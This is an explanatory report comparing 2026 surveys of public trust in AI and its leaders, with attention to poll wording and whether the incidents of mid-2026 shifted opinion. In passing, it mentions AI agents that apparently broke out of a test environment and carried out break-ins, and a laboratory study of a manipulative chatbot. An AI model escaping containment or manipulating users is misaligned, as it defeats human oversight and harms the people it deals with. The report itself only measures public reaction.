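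In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans whether they trusted nine AI leaders to act responsibly. Respondents were aged 18 to 34, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). A majority distrusted each leader, from 65% for Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, according to an article carried by Youboox. Karp is less famous than Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, who were also on the list, so some people may have said they did not trust him because they did not know who he was.

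YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November, avoids that problem by covering the leaders "of major AI companies" as a group and naming nobody. But YouGov asked how trustworthy they seem in general, whereas CNBC asked about one responsibility. A person could think these leaders are honest and still not trust them to manage a powerful technology.

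### Differences between countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compares surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans expect less from AI and are more sceptical. Edelman found a similar divide in 2024, as Fudzilla (2024) reported. People in nine rich countries, including France, Germany and the United States, rejected the growing use of AI by three to one. In India, China, Kenya, Nigeria, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, far more people accepted it than resisted it.

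Britain and the United States differ little by comparison. In parallel surveys in December 2025, YouGov found that 72% of Britons and 68% of Americans would not trust AI to act for them without approval. About three-quarters of people in each country were concerned that AI could threaten humanity.

A 2025 Fortune article on a later Edelman poll attributes the reluctance in developed economies to jobs lost through globalisation, and to a loss of trust in leaders and experts after COVID-19 and widespread disinformation. Amodei explains the public's negative view in the United States similarly, calling it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. *Tech's own goal*, an opinion piece in IPS Journal, argues that most people cannot assess claims about AI safety, so they judge the institutions behind them. It compares AI with vaccines, saying that public confidence in vaccines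 fell more because people lost trust in institutions than because of new scientific evidence.

These explanations fit Southeast Asia, where trust in government and optimism about AI are both high. But the surveys do not show that one causes the other, and fast economic growth could make people hopeful about both. Sampling may also matter, because where many people lack internet access, an online survey would mostly reach richer city dwellers, who may have more to gain from AI. Causes that go back decades cannot easily explain why so many more Americans decided within a single year that AI's leaders do not represent them. Amodei also places most of the blame outside his own industry.

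### Whether the incidents changed public trust

To measure how the incidents of July to September 2026 affected public trust, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after them. Different wording can produce very different results, as Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, shows by comparing five surveys. These are four of them, all with random samples of American adults:

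| Pollster and dates (2026) | What people chose between | Positive | Middle answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | More good or more harm in daily life | 34% | Not offered | 55% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | More good, more harm, or equal amounts | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | More excited, more concerned, or equally both | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | Good or bad for society | 42% | Not offered | 57% |

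The share of positive views was more than four times as high in the Ipsos poll, taken after the break-ins, as in Gallup's, taken before them. Most of that difference probably comes from the middle answer, which Gallup offered and Ipsos did not, rather than from a change in opinion.

Quinnipiac's comparison of trust in information from AI ends in March 2026, and Gallup's comparison of trust in businesses ends in May. Neither covers the incidents, so these surveys don't show how the incidents affected public trust.

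Some later polls asked about related fears. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% of Americans told Ipsos in October there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from 16 to 18 September, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The incidents may have contributed to both results, but we cannot tell without earlier answers to the same questions. In the Rutgers survey, the share of people angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. That rise spans almost two years, and people may be angry about jobs or data centres without having heard of the break-ins.

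In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked whether people thought the effects of "artificial intelligence (AI)" on society would be positive or negative. It asked almost the same question on 5 November in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). Someone who trusts AI to do work well can, for that very reason, expect it to harm society by replacing workers, so the answers don't directly measure trust.

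Even an exact repeat of a poll would need several earlier results for comparison, because opinion of AI was already getting worse. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the 11 months before March 2026. At that rate, it would have risen another 7 points by October even if no agent had left its test environment.

Pollsters would also need to ask who had heard of the incidents. In the laboratory, the people whose distrust spread to other AI assistants had just used the manipulative chatbot themselves, but someone who vaguely remembers a headline about Hugging Face may not connect it with the assistant on their phone. Comparing people who had heard the news with those who had not would help only if the same people had also been surveyed before July, because those who follow AI news closely may already have been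 more worried.
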